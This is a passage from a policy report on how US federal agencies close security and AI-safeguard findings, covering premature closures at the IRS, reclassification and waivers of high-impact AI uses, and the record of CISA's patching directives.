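As evidence of progress, the IRS reported that the share of closures failing its internal quality reviews fell from 38.9% in 2020 to 1.67% in 2024. These reviews mainly check documents, so the rate could fall to zero while servers went unpatched. TIGTA agreed with the internal reviewers on all nine fixes in its sample that they had also reviewed. The two closures with inadequate documents were among the 11 that the internal reviewers hadn't sampled, which may mean that the reviews work or may be luck.

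### Other agencies

Other agencies also close items too early, although few have such a long series of tests as the IRS. TIGTA noted that GAO had criticized the IRS in March 2012 and March 2013 for not promptly correcting known vulnerabilities, and had found that the IRS's process for following up on fixes didn't always work as intended.

The Energy Department's inspector general (IG) did a small version of TIGTA's test outside cybersecurity. ExchangeMonitor's *IG Says DOE Not Effectively Completing Audit Report Corrective Actions* (2016) reports that the IG revisited four of its own audits and found that the department had closed the recommendations in three of them with incomplete or ineffective fixes. In one, officials had agreed to turn down heating and cooling in unoccupied buildings. At two sites in Tennessee, 29 buildings had the equipment to do this, but staff were using it in only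 11. The IG estimated the waste at up to $11.5 million a year. As with the IRS's databases, staff had done the work in some places and closed the item for all of them. Four audits are too few to estimate how often this happens.

The IG also found that the department had missed its one-year deadline for corrective actions on 88% of the 48 audit reports it closed in fiscal 2011 to 2014. Five of the reports took more than five years. The department responded by dropping the deadline, arguing that some fixes are urgent and others need longer. That is reasonable, but it means the department could have far fewer late items without fixing anything sooner.

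There is less evidence on closed POAMs. VA's auditors once recommended that staff close POAMs only with evidence of a repair, which implies that some had been closed without it. The auditors have since dropped that recommendation. At the IRS, closed POAMs were reviewed late, so premature closures had more time to go unnoticed.

TIGTA's rates may not apply to POAMs. Many POAMs cover a specific flaw that a scanner can recheck, so a false closure is easy to catch if anyone runs the scan. A PCA often covers a practice across the whole agency, so it is harder to finish and check. But agency staff can close many POAMs without outside review, while the IRS knew that TIGTA might test its PCAs.

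### What premature closure does to an AI backlog

Suppose the hypothetical department with 126 AI shortfalls reports closing 100 of them. Its closure rate is 79%, and 26 shortfalls appear to remain. The table applies three rates of premature closure: 40%, close to the rates in the IRS security audits of 2013 and 2018; 25%, close to the rate in the 2020 audit; and 5%, the 2024 rate.

| Share of closures that are premature | 40% | 25% | 5% |
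|---|---|---|---|
| Shortfalls really fixed | 60 | 75 | 95 |
| Closed but not fixed | 40 | 25 | 5 |
| Shortfalls that really remain | 66 | 51 | 31 |
| True closure rate | 48% | 60% | 75% |
| Chance that a use with three closed shortfalls has really fixed all three | 22% | 42% | 86% |

If 40% of closures are premature, the real backlog is two and a half times the reported one. The last row matters most under M-25-21, because a high-impact use has to meet every minimum practice to stay in operation. Even if only 25% of closures are premature, a use with three closed shortfalls is more likely than not to still have at least one. The row assumes that premature closures are random. If a few careless offices make most of them, more uses will have no shortfalls left, and the others will have more.

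Premature closure also distorts comparisons between offices. An office that reports 100 closures, 40% of them premature, has fixed 60 shortfalls. An office that reports 80 closures, 5% of them premature, has fixed 76, but a manager who ranks the two by closures will put the first office ahead.

False closures also make the backlog look quicker to clear. At four closures a month, the department would appear to finish all 126 items in about two years and seven months. If it later discovered the false closures and had to redo them at the same pace and with the same false-closure rate, it would need about four years and four months at a rate of 40%, three and a half years at 25%, and two years and nine months at 5%.

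Falsely closing an AI shortfall can keep a use running that should have stopped. When staff close a security POAM too early, the weakness loses its owner and due date, but the system could lawfully have stayed on anyway. Agencies themselves fill in the inventory fields that would reveal a false AI closure.

For most agencies the higher rates are probably a better guide than 5%. The IRS reached 5% after TIGTA had repeatedly tested its closures for more than a decade, whereas agencies have had to meet the current AI practices only since April 2026. Several of the practices are also the kind of ongoing work that the IRS's reviewers judged badly. A written appeals procedure, for example, doesn't prove that anyone reviews appeals from people harmed by the AI.

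### Who can still check

Even at the IRS, outside auditors tested only a small share of closed items. Over 11 years, TIGTA tested 97 of the roughly 750 fixes in the groups it sampled, or about one in eight. In 2013 it tested only 19, and it cited that year's across-the-board federal spending cuts as a reason for using a small judgmental sample.

Inspectors general (IGs) have had less capacity since January 2025. *Who watches the watchdogs?* (Newhouse, 2026) reports that President Trump has fired nearly 20 of them and that in 2025 his administration put a hold on funding for the council that coordinates their offices. The average IG office in a Cabinet department has shrunk by 19% since the end of 2024, and the offices are producing fewer oversight reports, according to figures from the Partnership for Public Service, a nonprofit, reported in *Inspectors general are conducting fewer oversight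 reports after 18 months of upheaval* (Newhouse, 2026). Retesting of closed items may decline even more, because the law requires the yearly security evaluation and an IG that has to cut something will probably cut optional work first.

Independence matters as much as staff, since a retest usually embarrasses the agency. *From Watchdogs to 'Lapdogs'* (Katz and Alms, 2026) describes canceled reports and deleted web pages at IG offices. An acting IG at the Education Department seems to have lost the job over a report on how layoffs had hindered work that Congress requires (Newhouse, 2026, *Education Department layoffs hindered congressionally mandated activities, inspector general reports*). House Republicans have also introduced a bill to abolish the IG council. The bill's supporters have a real complaint, because GAO found that the council often missed requirements when it investigated allegations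 against IGs (Newhouse, 2026, *Inspector general group would be axed under new House GOP bill*).

GAO has its own staff, but it still needs the agencies' records. In *DOGE* (2026), published in September, GAO tried to find out whether six agencies had protected their systems when they gave access to teams from the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), an initiative that President Trump created in January 2025. Four agencies reported that the teams had access to more than 23 systems, but they didn't supply enough information for GAO to determine how much access. Three provided limited documents about security controls. The Small Business Administration and VA didn't respond to GAO's requests about access.

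*Agencies largely stonewall GAO on audit of DOGE's data practices* (Bracken, 2026) describes the agencies' reasons for resisting the audit. Three agencies cited pending lawsuits or the nature of the information. The general counsel of the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration doubted that GAO could legally audit an agency at the request of a committee's ranking member, who belongs to the minority party. GAO replied that none of this reduced its legal right to the records, and that it had routinely obtained similar ones for earlier cybersecurity audits, including from some of the same agencies.

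GAO had the same trouble in a broader review published in August. It asked 25 agencies for records on DOGE staff, and 10 either didn't provide them or missed the deadline, MeriTalk reported. Russell Vought, the director of OMB, has questioned whether GAO should exist, according to the Daily Herald. OMB also oversees the AI rules, so it may not put much pressure on an agency that refuses to show GAO its AI records.

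Agencies may be more open about ordinary security repairs than about DOGE, which is an unusually political subject. VA ignored GAO's questions about DOGE, but during the same period its IG's contractor tested 24 of its major systems. TIGTA also still has access to the IRS, as its September 2026 work on AI data shows. However, TIGTA's latest retest covered fixes the IRS had closed by September 2022, before the agency cut its IT staff by a reported 42%, so the 5% rate comes from a time when the IRS had far more people to finish and check repairs.

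## How a shortfall leaves the list without being fixed

An agency can close a weakness prematurely by falsely claiming that staff finished the repair. It can also get the weakness off its list, or out of its overdue count, without claiming a fix. An official can accept the risk, extend the due date, merge the record into another or cancel it, or the agency can retire the whole system. For an AI shortfall, the agency can also waive the safeguard, move the AI back to a pilot or decide that the use isn't high-impact. Each of these is sometimes the right decision, but a justified decision can look the same to outsiders as an evasion.

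| Exit | Legitimate when | Evidence of a sound use | Sign of evasion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk acceptance | The repair would cost more than the harm it prevents | Signed reasons, stopgap safeguards and a date to look again | Nobody can find the decision, or one signature covers many weaknesses |
| Extension | Something unforeseen delayed the repair | The original date, the reason for the delay and the steps finished so far | Repeated extensions with no step finished in between |
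| Merging | Several records have one cause | The new record lists the old ones and keeps the oldest date | The new record has a fresh date or covers less |
| Cancellation | The finding was wrong, or the fix no longer matters | Agreement from whoever made the finding | The office that owes the repair cancels it alone |
| Waiver | The safeguard would raise overall risk or block critical work | A risk assessment of that use and a public summary | The real reason is a lack of time or staff |
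| Reclassification | The first label was too broad | A reason based on how staff use the output | The label changes near a deadline and the use doesn't |
| Return to pilot | The agency cuts the use back to a small trial | A limit on its size and an end date | Only the label changes |
| Retirement | The agency has stopped using the system | A shutdown date and an account of what replaced it | A similar tool appears under another name |

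Almost all of this evidence comes from the agency itself, which may not record it unless somebody insists.

### Accepted risks and extended dates

About one in 20 of the POAMs that the IRS closed from 2018 to 2022 ended in a risk acceptance. Whether those decisions were good depends on the reasons for them, which the IRS has a poor history of recording. In 2014, TIGTA's *Internal Revenue Service Does Not Adequately Manage Information Technology Security Risk-Based Decisions* found that the agency kept minimal information about its decisions to accept security risks and didn't require documents explaining them. The agency logged the decisions in a basic spreadsheet with 10 columns, according to Nextgov's *Risky Business at IRS When It Comes to IT Security, IG Finds* (2014). Officials could also accept risks outside the official process, and the Cybersecurity office, which ran that process,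 might never learn of them.

That meant nobody at the IRS could add up the risk it had accepted. If five offices each accept a minor flaw on connected systems, an attacker may be able to combine the flaws, and none of the five signers would have known that this was possible. A decade later, the IRS still lacked risk decisions for almost all of its 939 outdated or unauthorized software products.

According to Nextgov's *IRS must speed up efforts to resolve IT security weaknesses* (2023), the central IRS team had to review weaknesses accepted without repair as well as those that were repaired. Its closure reviews often ran late, so a bad acceptance could go unnoticed for longer.

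Auditors sometimes recommend accepting a risk. The IRS was letting accounts stay on one of its security systems after 365 days of inactivity, and TIGTA recommended that the chief information officer accept that risk in writing, according to Accounting Today's *TIGTA says IRS must improve cybersecurity log management*. Doing so wouldn't make the accounts safer, but an official would have to consider the risk and answer for it.

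The Office of Personnel Management (OPM) is the clearest case of an agency granting extensions instead of doing the work. In April 2015, its chief information officer, Donna Seymour, extended the security authorizations of systems whose approvals had expired or would expire by the end of fiscal 2016. OPM was modernizing its technology, and she argued that every system would need a new authorization afterward anyway. This made some sense because it avoided assessing a system twice in two years, but OPM had also stopped the assessments that turn up many of a system's weaknesses. FedScoop's *Audit* reported that OPM's inspector general (IG) warned of "extreme risk" and was still finding significant problems with the agency's security assessments two years after its data breaches. Federal News Network reported that the IG later credited OPM with spending significant resources to reauthorize the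 systems it had neglected.

At Homeland Security, offices simply let approvals lapse. In fiscal 2016, they were operating 79 unclassified systems with expired authorizations, HSToday reported.

An auditor can spot repeated extensions only if the old dates are kept. The Environmental Protection Agency's tracking system lacked controls to stop unauthorized changes to key fields, and its audit logs didn't record such changes, according to MeriTalk's *EPA Failing to Monitor for Cyber Weaknesses, IG Says*. In a system like that, someone could move a due date by a year with no record of the change. The inspector general also found an EPA office tracking vulnerabilities outside the system.

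### What agencies did at the April 2026 deadline

Agencies still had a lot to do before the April 3, 2026 deadline. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) found that more than 85% of deployed high-impact uses in the 2025 inventories lacked some required information about safeguards. Agencies had published most of those inventories early in 2026. After the deadline, FedScoop asked 28 agencies what they had done and compared some of their answers with their inventories.

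| Agency | What it told FedScoop | What its updated inventory showed |
|---|---|---|
| Veterans Affairs | It had complied | Entries in all nine risk fields for 90 deployed high-impact uses; four others moved to pre-deployment or retired |
| Labor | It had paused or discontinued any use that fell short | One high-impact use, a tool that removes personal information |
| NASA | Its one high-impact use had proper guardrails, and it had removed uses that fell short | Monitoring still in development and no finished independent review for that one use |
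| State | It had decommissioned nothing | One high-impact use retired after a pilot; no information on appeals for the other two |
| EPA | It was still confirming the status of its uses | A records management system no longer high-impact; one deployed high-impact use still short of the requirements |
| Energy | No reply | Two deployed Microsoft Copilot tools at Oak Ridge National Laboratory no longer high-impact |
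| General Services Administration | It hadn't had to terminate anything | No risk levels |

NASA's statement conflicts with its inventory. If NASA was already using the tool, it needed a finished independent review, a waiver or a certified pilot to continue, and "in progress" is none of these. State's two accounts are easier to reconcile, because a pilot can end without anybody shutting it down for noncompliance. State's missing appeals information is ambiguous, since the department may have decided that appeals weren't appropriate.

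VA did the most visible work. It had about 94 high-impact uses in operation and took four (4%) out of use, assuming no others changed status. The rest include tools that help review colonoscopies and breast exams, which VA would have had good reason to keep running. But an entry in a risk field isn't necessarily a "yes", and NASA's fields had entries too. VA may also have finished much of the work earlier without reporting it. Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the Biden administration's AI policies, said in FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* that VA's 2024 inventory described its safeguards in more detail than the 2025 one.

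Outsiders can't check Labor's claim because its earlier inventory didn't list risk levels. They can't tell how many high-impact uses Labor had before the deadline, or which it paused.

FedScoop's survey found eight AI uses that left the deployed high-impact category or the high-impact list, not counting any at Labor and NASA, which gave no numbers. VA and State took five out of use, and EPA and Energy relabeled three. The relabeling may be right, since a general writing assistant like Copilot may play no part in decisions about people's rights, though that depends on what staff ask it to do.

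The National Science Foundation, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and the Small Business Administration (SBA) had identified no high-impact uses. The departments of Transportation, Commerce, Health and Human Services (HHS), Justice and Homeland Security neither replied to FedScoop nor posted an updated inventory, although OMB had told agencies to update theirs "as appropriate" to reflect the April deadline. Homeland Security had been in a partial shutdown for more than 50 days, but Darrell West of Brookings didn't accept that as an excuse because the department had known the deadline for a year.

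The Department of Transportation was further behind than a missing update would suggest. Its July 2026 AI policy gave components up to six months to list the AI activities they already had (Department of Transportation, 2026). Some of those lists could arrive nine months after the deadline for bringing every high-impact use into compliance.

### Deciding that a use isn't high-impact

Agencies were also changing labels before April. Brookings matched more than 1,000 uses in the 2024 and 2025 inventories by agency and name. Of the matched uses flagged as affecting rights or safety in 2024, 175 were labeled high-impact in 2025 and 32 were not, including nine law enforcement uses at Justice. Some of those nine help sort threats at FBI field offices. Another eight uses weren't flagged in 2024 but were labeled high-impact in 2025. Part of the change may come from OMB's new definition, but for more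 than half of the downgrades, agencies said the AI wasn't the principal basis for a decision.

Matching by name also misses any use that an agency renames. In 2024, HHS listed an AI tool for "triaging" reports about the safety of migrant children it had released from its care. The tool recommended which reports staff should handle first. The 2025 inventory lists a very similar tool for "structuring" the same reports and doesn't mention priorities, according to FedScoop's *Fewer than 1% of HHS’s AI uses are ‘high impact’*. HHS now says the tool isn't high-impact because it only extracts data and checks that forms are complete. If HHS removed the ranking feature, the tool is less risky and the new label may be right. If it only rewrote the description, staff who receive hundreds of these reports a day may still be relying on the AI to choose which child's case to open first.

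The 2025 inventories also added a category for uses that OMB presumes are high-impact but the agency has determined are not. The counts allow a rough comparison of how readily agencies grant this exemption.

| 2025 inventories | High-impact | Presumed high-impact, determined not | Determinations as a share of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| All agencies | 445 | 110 | 20% |
| Homeland Security (active uses) | 51 | 46 | 47% |
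| HHS | 2 | 13 | 87% |

The true shares could be higher, because an agency can skip the presumption and call a use not high-impact from the start. HHS did that with a planned tool that would read scholarship applicants' essays and "do the first cut at scoring".

OPM has made the best case for narrower labels. In August 2026 it told agencies that AI for writing job announcements, evaluating applicants and checking files before an offer generally isn't high-impact, according to *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use* (Alder, 2026). OPM's chief information officer, Adam Starr, said "overly cautious" agencies had been treating any hiring AI as high-impact. His account is plausible, since federal technologists described a risk-averse culture to Brookings. An agency that writes an impact assessment for a tool that drafts job announcements has less time to assess one that screens patients.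 OPM also argued that an AI's output isn't the principal basis for a decision when an official independently reviews the data and the reasoning, because that review gives the decision its own justification.

The argument holds for the applicants the official reviews. Suppose 2,000 people apply for a job and an AI model recommends 50 of them. An official studies those 50 applications carefully and hires five people. The official's review justifies the five hires, but nobody reviewed the other 1,950 applications, so the model's output was the only basis for rejecting them. The same is true of any tool that sorts a queue too long for staff to finish.

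Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology saw OPM's guidance as generally a positive step but was most concerned about its treatment of applicant evaluations. In *The Influence of AI on Human Decisions in DHS Surveillance*, Froude (2026) calls Homeland Security's similar defense, that a human reviews the output, a fallacy. Friedler suggested asking only whether the AI is part of the decision-making process. That question is much easier to answer, but it would bring back many of the low-risk tools OPM wants to exclude.

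In January 2026, the SBA signed a $300,000 contract with the software company Palantir for a pilot to detect fraud in pandemic loans. Its managers told the agency's inspector general (IG) that the pilot wasn't high-impact, even though the model could flag loans as fraudulent. The IG publicly disagreed, according to *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (Bracken, 2026). Fraud detection is on OMB's list of presumed high-impact uses, so the managers needed to justify their position in writing. The pilot was also missing from the SBA's inventory, though OMB requires agencies to list pilots. In September the SBA agreed to all six of the IG's recommendations, including one to develop a better process for identifying high-impact uses, but it had already expanded its work with Palantir.

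### Homeland Security and Justice since April

In January 2026, Homeland Security listed Mobile Fortify as high-impact. Immigration agents use the app to identify people by their faces or fingerprints. Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) had been using it since May 2025 without a finished impact assessment, monitoring, a fail-safe or an appeals process, according to FedScoop's *ICE drives AI use case growth within Homeland Security* (2026). The department published nothing more until July. By then it had filled in most of the missing safeguard information for its high-impact uses, according to FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026). If the department finished that work after the April 3 deadline, it should have switched those uses off in the meantime or found a lawful exception, and it hasn't said which it did.

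Only some of the July changes have an explanation. Customs and Border Protection decided that an app for identifying travelers wasn't high-impact, gave no reason and erased the safeguard information it had already published. The department explained its downgrade of a visa database that officers search with facial recognition, saying it works as an advanced search function. ICE moved its license plate tool, in operation since September 2025, back to a pilot and deleted all its safeguard entries, which had read "in-progress". ICE didn't say how it had limited the tool's scale or duration to make it a pilot.

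ICE also retired two high-impact tools. One had scored immigrants since 2019 on how likely they were to abscond. The other, which screened résumés, had been running for only a few months and had several unfinished safeguards in January. M-25-21 asks agencies to stop using such a tool, although the inventory doesn't say why ICE stopped. The Transportation Security Administration (TSA) dropped its assistant for sorting customer questions from the list without giving a reason, even though OMB wants a discontinued use to appear once more as retired. TSA did reclassify one screening tool as high-impact, but the tool went live in June, and the department said that an appeals process was "not applicable". Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology objected that the tool could lead to somebody being detained or prevented from traveling.

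GAO found in February that the January version of the inventory had the required information, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Required Information in DHS AI Inventory; Oversight Questions Remain* (2026). The department deleted entries five months later. But by October, Levinson-Waldman and Stafford (2026), in *DHS’s AI Inventory Reveals the Limits of Federal AI Transparency Law*, concluded that the department and ICE had failed to meet even the administration's minimal transparency standards. GAO's finding doesn't mean the safeguards existed, because an agency that answers "in-progress" has still supplied the information.

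Less is known about the Justice Department. More than 100 of the 300-plus AI uses in its inventory, or 36%, were high-impact. Before the deadline, none of the FBI's nine high-impact uses had a completed impact assessment, and other parts of the department reported similar delays, according to MeriTalk's *DOJ Says AI Use Cases Grew Nearly 31% in 2025*. The department's high-impact uses include a tool that estimates prisoners' risk of reoffending, FedScoop reported. The department doesn't appear to have published an update since, so outsiders can't tell whether it finished the assessments, stopped using the tools or kept using them without the safeguards.

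### Why there are so few waivers

In April, FedScoop identified only one waiver, the Energy Department's for the document-search tool at Los Alamos. The inventory entry reads "Agency CAIO has waived this minimum practice and reported such waiver to OMB" (CAIO stands for chief AI officer), and the other safeguard fields have answers. Labor had said in its compliance plan that it expected no waivers, and Homeland Security's and the General Services Administration's plans didn't disclose any, according to Langevin.

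One waiver against 110 determinations doesn't mean that agencies rarely need exceptions, because a determination takes much less paperwork than a waiver. Anex-Ries noted that the justifications HHS published were only two sentences long. An agency that wants to avoid work and attention will choose the determination. If waivers become more common while determinations fall, agencies may be becoming more honest.

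Agencies can also set stricter or looser waiver rules than OMB's. The National Archives allows waivers only in "exceptional circumstances" and with a clear written determination, according to the National Law Review. Homeland Security's new AI directive, in effect since September 2026, is looser. It lets the chief AI officer waive any of its requirements, including its bans on certain uses, Wilkinson (2026) reported in *What's new in Homeland Security's updated AI policy*. Bowman said the directive does not require independent review by the privacy or civil rights offices, public notice or an expiration date.

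A waiver under the directive must be consistent with government-wide policy, so on paper the chief AI officer can still waive one of the seven minimum practices only on grounds OMB allows. Protections found only in the directive, such as its ban on improper large-scale surveillance, are at greater risk. ICE awarded a $125 million contract that month for services that would let it monitor a million people.

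Officials may soon also have a personal reason to sign risk acceptances. Joint guidance on buying AI, published by the Department of the Interior (2026), suggests exploring recognition and bonuses for "responsible risk acceptance" that speeds up the work. Rewards could help, because officials who take sensible risks get blamed when something fails and seldom get credit when nothing does. But it is hard to judge whether an acceptance was responsible until the AI has been in use for a while, and a bonus for speed would probably be paid before then.

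### What an outsider can check

Saving a copy of each inventory makes it possible to find deleted entries later, because agencies replace old versions. Homeland Security's deletions, for example, show up only in a comparison of its January and July files. It helps to match entries by what the tool does as well as by name, because OMB lets agencies remove the identification numbers from the public version.

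The reason given for reclassifying a use can be checked against the agency's own description of the output. "Not a principal basis" is believable for a tool that finds documents, but it needs much more explanation for one that scores, ranks or recommends people, especially if staff never see the cases at the bottom of the ranking. For a use relabeled as a pilot, the start date and the number of people affected matter, because a tool that has run across the country for a year is hard to call a limited trial. A waiver can be checked against the summary on the agency's AI page, or against the published count if the use itself is secret.

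The easiest way to check whether an agency has retired a tool is to look at its spending. The SBA's fraud pilot was missing from the inventory but appeared in federal contracting records, and an agency that keeps paying for a tool it says it has retired should have to explain why. The inventory alone seldom has enough detail to settle a doubtful case. Schneier on Security's *AI Use by the US Government Is Ballooning* found that its descriptions are typically one sentence long.

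An inspector general can check the system's logs to see whether staff stopped using it. To test a claim that people make the decisions, the IG could have staff decide a random sample of cases without the AI's output and compare the results with similar cases where they had it. If the decisions differ substantially, the AI is influencing them, and the agency will struggle to defend its label.

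## Which tracking rules have led to more fixes

The clearest gains came when someone outside an agency set a short deadline and then checked the agency's machines to see whether staff had met it. The Department of Homeland Security has done this since 2015 for systems that are publicly reachable over the internet. There is much less evidence for the other rules that agencies and auditors have tried, such as letting an inspector general decide when an item closes, limiting what an agency can put off, setting percentage targets and publishing grades.

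### Deadlines checked by scanning

In May 2015 Homeland Security issued directive 15-01, which gave civilian agencies 30 days to fix any critical flaw that the department's scanners found on their internet-facing systems. Agencies previously had no common deadline for such flaws. An agency that missed the deadline had to send the department a plan, then monthly updates until it fixed the flaw. The department kept scanning, so it could see for itself whether the flaw was still there.

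GAO's *DHS Directives Have Strengthened Federal Cybersecurity, but Improvements Are Needed* (2020) gives the results for the first four years, each running from late May to late May:

| | 2015–16 | 2016–17 | 2017–18 | 2018–19 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critical flaws closed within 30 days | 58% | 87% | 85% | 61% |
| Median days to close | 16 | 6 | 6 | 11 |
| Average days to close | 53 | 18 | 13 | 34 |

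Over the four years, agencies fixed about 2,500 of 3,600 critical flaws (69%) on time. GAO picked 12 agencies at random from those that spent more than $30 million a year on cybersecurity. Their on-time share rose from 61% in the first year to 90% in the second.

All four years in the table came after the directive, so they don't show how agencies did without it. The closest baseline comes from Chris Krebs, then the director of CISA, which now runs the scans. FedScoop's *Why patch management now takes agencies 20 days instead of 149* reports that he said in 2019 that agencies' average time to patch a critical flaw had fallen from 149 days to 20. The 20-day average is consistent with GAO's figures. The 149-day average is harder to judge because the article doesn't explain how CISA measured it, and GAO warned that a few extreme cases raise such averages.

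The deadline was 30 days in both years, so it alone doesn't explain the jump from 58% to 87%. Staff may have learned to act on the department's weekly reports, or the first scans may have found old flaws that took longer to fix.

Officials blamed the drop to 61% on the 35-day partial government shutdown in the winter of 2018–19, which probably explains much of it. A flaw found during the shutdown or in the 30 days before it could have missed its deadline because the staff who would have fixed it were on furlough. Those 65 days are 18% of the year. If flaws were found at an even pace, and agencies missed the deadline for every flaw found in those 65 days but fixed 85% of the rest on time, as in the year before, the share fixed on time would have been about 70%. The other nine points would have to come from more flaws than usual being found around the shutdown, slow catch-up afterward, or a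 real decline.

CISA replaced the directive in April 2019 with a stricter one, 19-02. Agencies now had 15 days for critical flaws and 30 for high ones. CISA's *BOD 19-02* (BOD stands for binding operational directive) sets out how the process works:

1. The clock starts when the scanner detects the flaw, even if the agency hears about it later. Since June 2019, CISA has sent an alert within 24 hours.
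2. The scanner checks again automatically. CISA lists the flaw as mitigated only when the scanner no longer finds it.
3. If the deadline passes, CISA sends the agency a partly completed plan. The agency has three working days to add what is holding up the repair, how it is limiting the risk meanwhile, and when it expects to finish.
4. CISA can take the delay to the agency's senior leaders, and it sends OMB a report every month.

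An agency that says a finding is a false alarm has to send CISA evidence. If CISA agrees, the exemption lasts 365 days, and then the agency has to make its case again. Most ways of removing a weakness from an agency's own list need no outside approval and never expire.

CISA official Matthew Hartman told FedTech (2019) that average repair times had already fallen below the new limits. His figure covered only flaws that agencies had closed. If an agency closes nine flaws in five days each and leaves a tenth open for a year, its average for closed flaws is still five days.

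### Directives without a scanner

Homeland Security couldn't check some of its directives from outside, which allows a rough comparison. Of the five GAO examined, the department checked two by scanning and relied on agencies' own reports for the other three.

One of those three, issued in September 2016, gave agencies 45 days to secure firewalls and other network devices against known hacking tools. Six months later, they had dealt with about half of the devices. They reported finishing in October 2018, about two years late. Of the 12 agencies GAO reviewed, five met the deadline and five sent the required plans until they finished. The other two couldn't show that they had finished, although the department had recorded every agency as complete.

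The comparison isn't a fair test of scanning, because many of the devices were too old to patch and had to be replaced, while a critical flaw on a web server may need only a patch. But the age of the equipment doesn't explain why two agencies had no proof of their repairs. The department had no scanner to check the work and had accepted the agencies' word that it was done.

Scanning can also catch repairs that don't last. A 2017 directive required several email and web security settings, and by May 2019 agencies had put each one in place on 83% to 99% of their internet domains. Only six of 83 agencies (7%) had every setting on every domain. The count was also six in October 2018, but three agencies had since reached full compliance and three had fallen out of it. If the department had closed each agency's item when it first complied, it would have missed those three lapses.

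More than 50 agencies couldn't comply on their own because their email vendors didn't let customers turn off an outdated form of encryption. Homeland Security granted a temporary exception seven months after the deadline and pressed the vendors itself. An agency that can't get test results from the vendor of an AI model it buys is in a similar position, but under M-25-21 no central office negotiates for it.

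Outside checks that people must carry out are much harder to sustain. The Department of Homeland Security was supposed to do 142 in-depth assessments of the government's most critical systems each year. It completed 61 in fiscal 2018 and 73 in fiscal 2019, about half.

### Flaws that attackers already use

In November 2021 CISA began setting deadlines for federal agencies to fix flaws that attackers are known to have used. Its public catalog lists only those that have a fix available. CISA's *BOD 22-01* gave agencies two weeks for recent flaws and six months for those identified before 2021, and told them to automate their reporting through a federal dashboard. Agencies that missed the deadlines faced no penalty, according to SecurityWeek's *CISA Directs Federal Agencies to Prioritize Security Patches Based on Risk*.

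The Record's *CISA* describes 2023 testimony by Eric Goldstein, then a senior official at CISA. He said agencies had fixed more than 12 million instances of cataloged flaws in two years, and the share left exposed for 45 days or more had fallen by 72%. Internet exposure to cataloged flaws had fallen by 79% in a year, even though the catalog had grown. Agencies also fixed cataloged flaws nine days faster on average than other flaws, and 36 days faster on internet-facing systems.

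These figures are hard to interpret without their starting points. The 12 million figure probably counts each machine separately, so one browser patch on 10,000 laptops would count 10,000 times. CISA had also only recently gained a live view of 102 agencies, so some of the growth in fixes may come from CISA seeing more of them. The nine-day gap could also widen simply because staff put off other repairs to meet the catalog's deadlines.

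Part of the 72% fall may come from a change in deadlines. *A Global View of the CISA KEV Catalog* (Edwards, 2024) reports that early entries in the catalog of known exploited vulnerabilities (KEV) tended to be older flaws, many with six months to fix, and that CISA moved to a three-week standard in early 2022. When fewer flaws have six-month deadlines, fewer will stay open past 45 days.

Edwards provides the best independent check because he works for Bitsight, which scans the whole internet, so his figures depend on neither CISA nor the agencies. He found that more than a million organizations met an average of 40% of CISA's deadlines, and that agencies bound by the directive were 63% more likely to meet them than other organizations. Taken at face value, that puts the agencies at about 65%. Help Net Security's *Critical vulnerabilities take 4.5 months on average to remediate* reports the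 same study's figure as 56% more likely, which would put them at about 62%. By either figure, agencies missed more than a third of the deadlines.

The other organizations are a useful comparison group because they had no duty to meet the deadlines. But they include schools and small firms with little security staff, while federal agencies get free scans and technical help from CISA. The gap therefore reflects everything CISA does for agencies, and the deadline may account for only part of it. Bitsight could also detect only about 20% of the flaws in the catalog, all of them visible from the internet, so the study doesn't cover flaws deep inside agency networks.

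A public list of dangerous flaws may help somewhat even when organizations aren't required to fix them. Across all organizations, half of the cataloged flaws were gone within 175 days, compared with 621 days for other flaws. But that effect may be fading. CyberScoop reported that Verizon found more than 13,000 organizations fully fixed 26% of cataloged flaws in 2025, down from 38% the year before, and that the median time for a full fix rose from 32 days to 43.

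Sistany (2026) points to the likely reason in *After Cheap Discovery*, an essay on the economics of known flaws. The number of cataloged flaws organizations faced grew by 78%, while the median time to close the ones they did close stayed at nine days. Staff worked as fast as before but reached a smaller share of the list. Verizon's figures don't separate out federal agencies, so we can't tell whether agencies fell behind too. Goldstein's and Edwards's numbers both predate the surge.

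### The new deadlines

In June, CISA (2026) combined the two directives into a new one, 26-04, telling agencies to fix the riskiest flaws faster and put off the rest. Agencies had to update their policies by August 7 and must start meeting the new deadlines on December 7, 2026, so there are no results yet.

The old deadline for fixing an internet-facing flaw depended on its severity score. The new one depends on whether the flaw is in CISA's catalog, whether outsiders can reach the machine over a public network, whether attackers can automate the attack, and whether the attack would give them total or only partial control. CERT/CC, a software security center at Carnegie Mellon University, sets out these four questions in *How to Use the CISA Response Timeline SSVC Decision Tree*.

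| Flaw and machine | Neither automatable nor total control | Automatable only | Total control only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not in catalog, not exposed | Next major upgrade | 60 days | Next major upgrade | 60 days |
| Not in catalog, exposed | 60 days | 14 days | 14 days | 3 days |
| In catalog, not exposed | 14 days | 14 days | 14 days | 3 days, plus a check for a break-in |
| In catalog, exposed | 14 days | 3 days | 3 days, plus a check for a break-in | 3 days, plus a check for a break-in |

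Under CMS's rules, staff had 30 days to patch the unpatched server in the claims-payment system. The patch can now wait for the next major upgrade if outsiders can't reach the server, no attacker is known to have used the flaw and an attack can't be automated. Staff have three days to patch the server if it faces the internet and attackers already use the flaw to take full control, and they must also check whether somebody has broken in.

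The new directive allows more time than 19-02 to fix some internet-facing flaws, up to 60 days, and much less for others. It should concentrate effort on the flaws attackers target.

### Closure by an inspector general

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses nuclear power plants, can't close its own audit items. When staff think they have finished one, the agency writes to its inspector general to describe the work and suggest closing it. The inspector general reviews the evidence and decides whether to close the item.

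*Status of Recommendations* (Virkar, 2026) describes how the IG closed a recommendation that the NRC make sure staff and contractors not yet enrolled in continuous background checks still got reinvestigated. The NRC reported on December 30, 2025 that it had a process for this and suggested closing the item. The IG reviewed the evidence, confirmed that the process existed, and closed the item on January 26.

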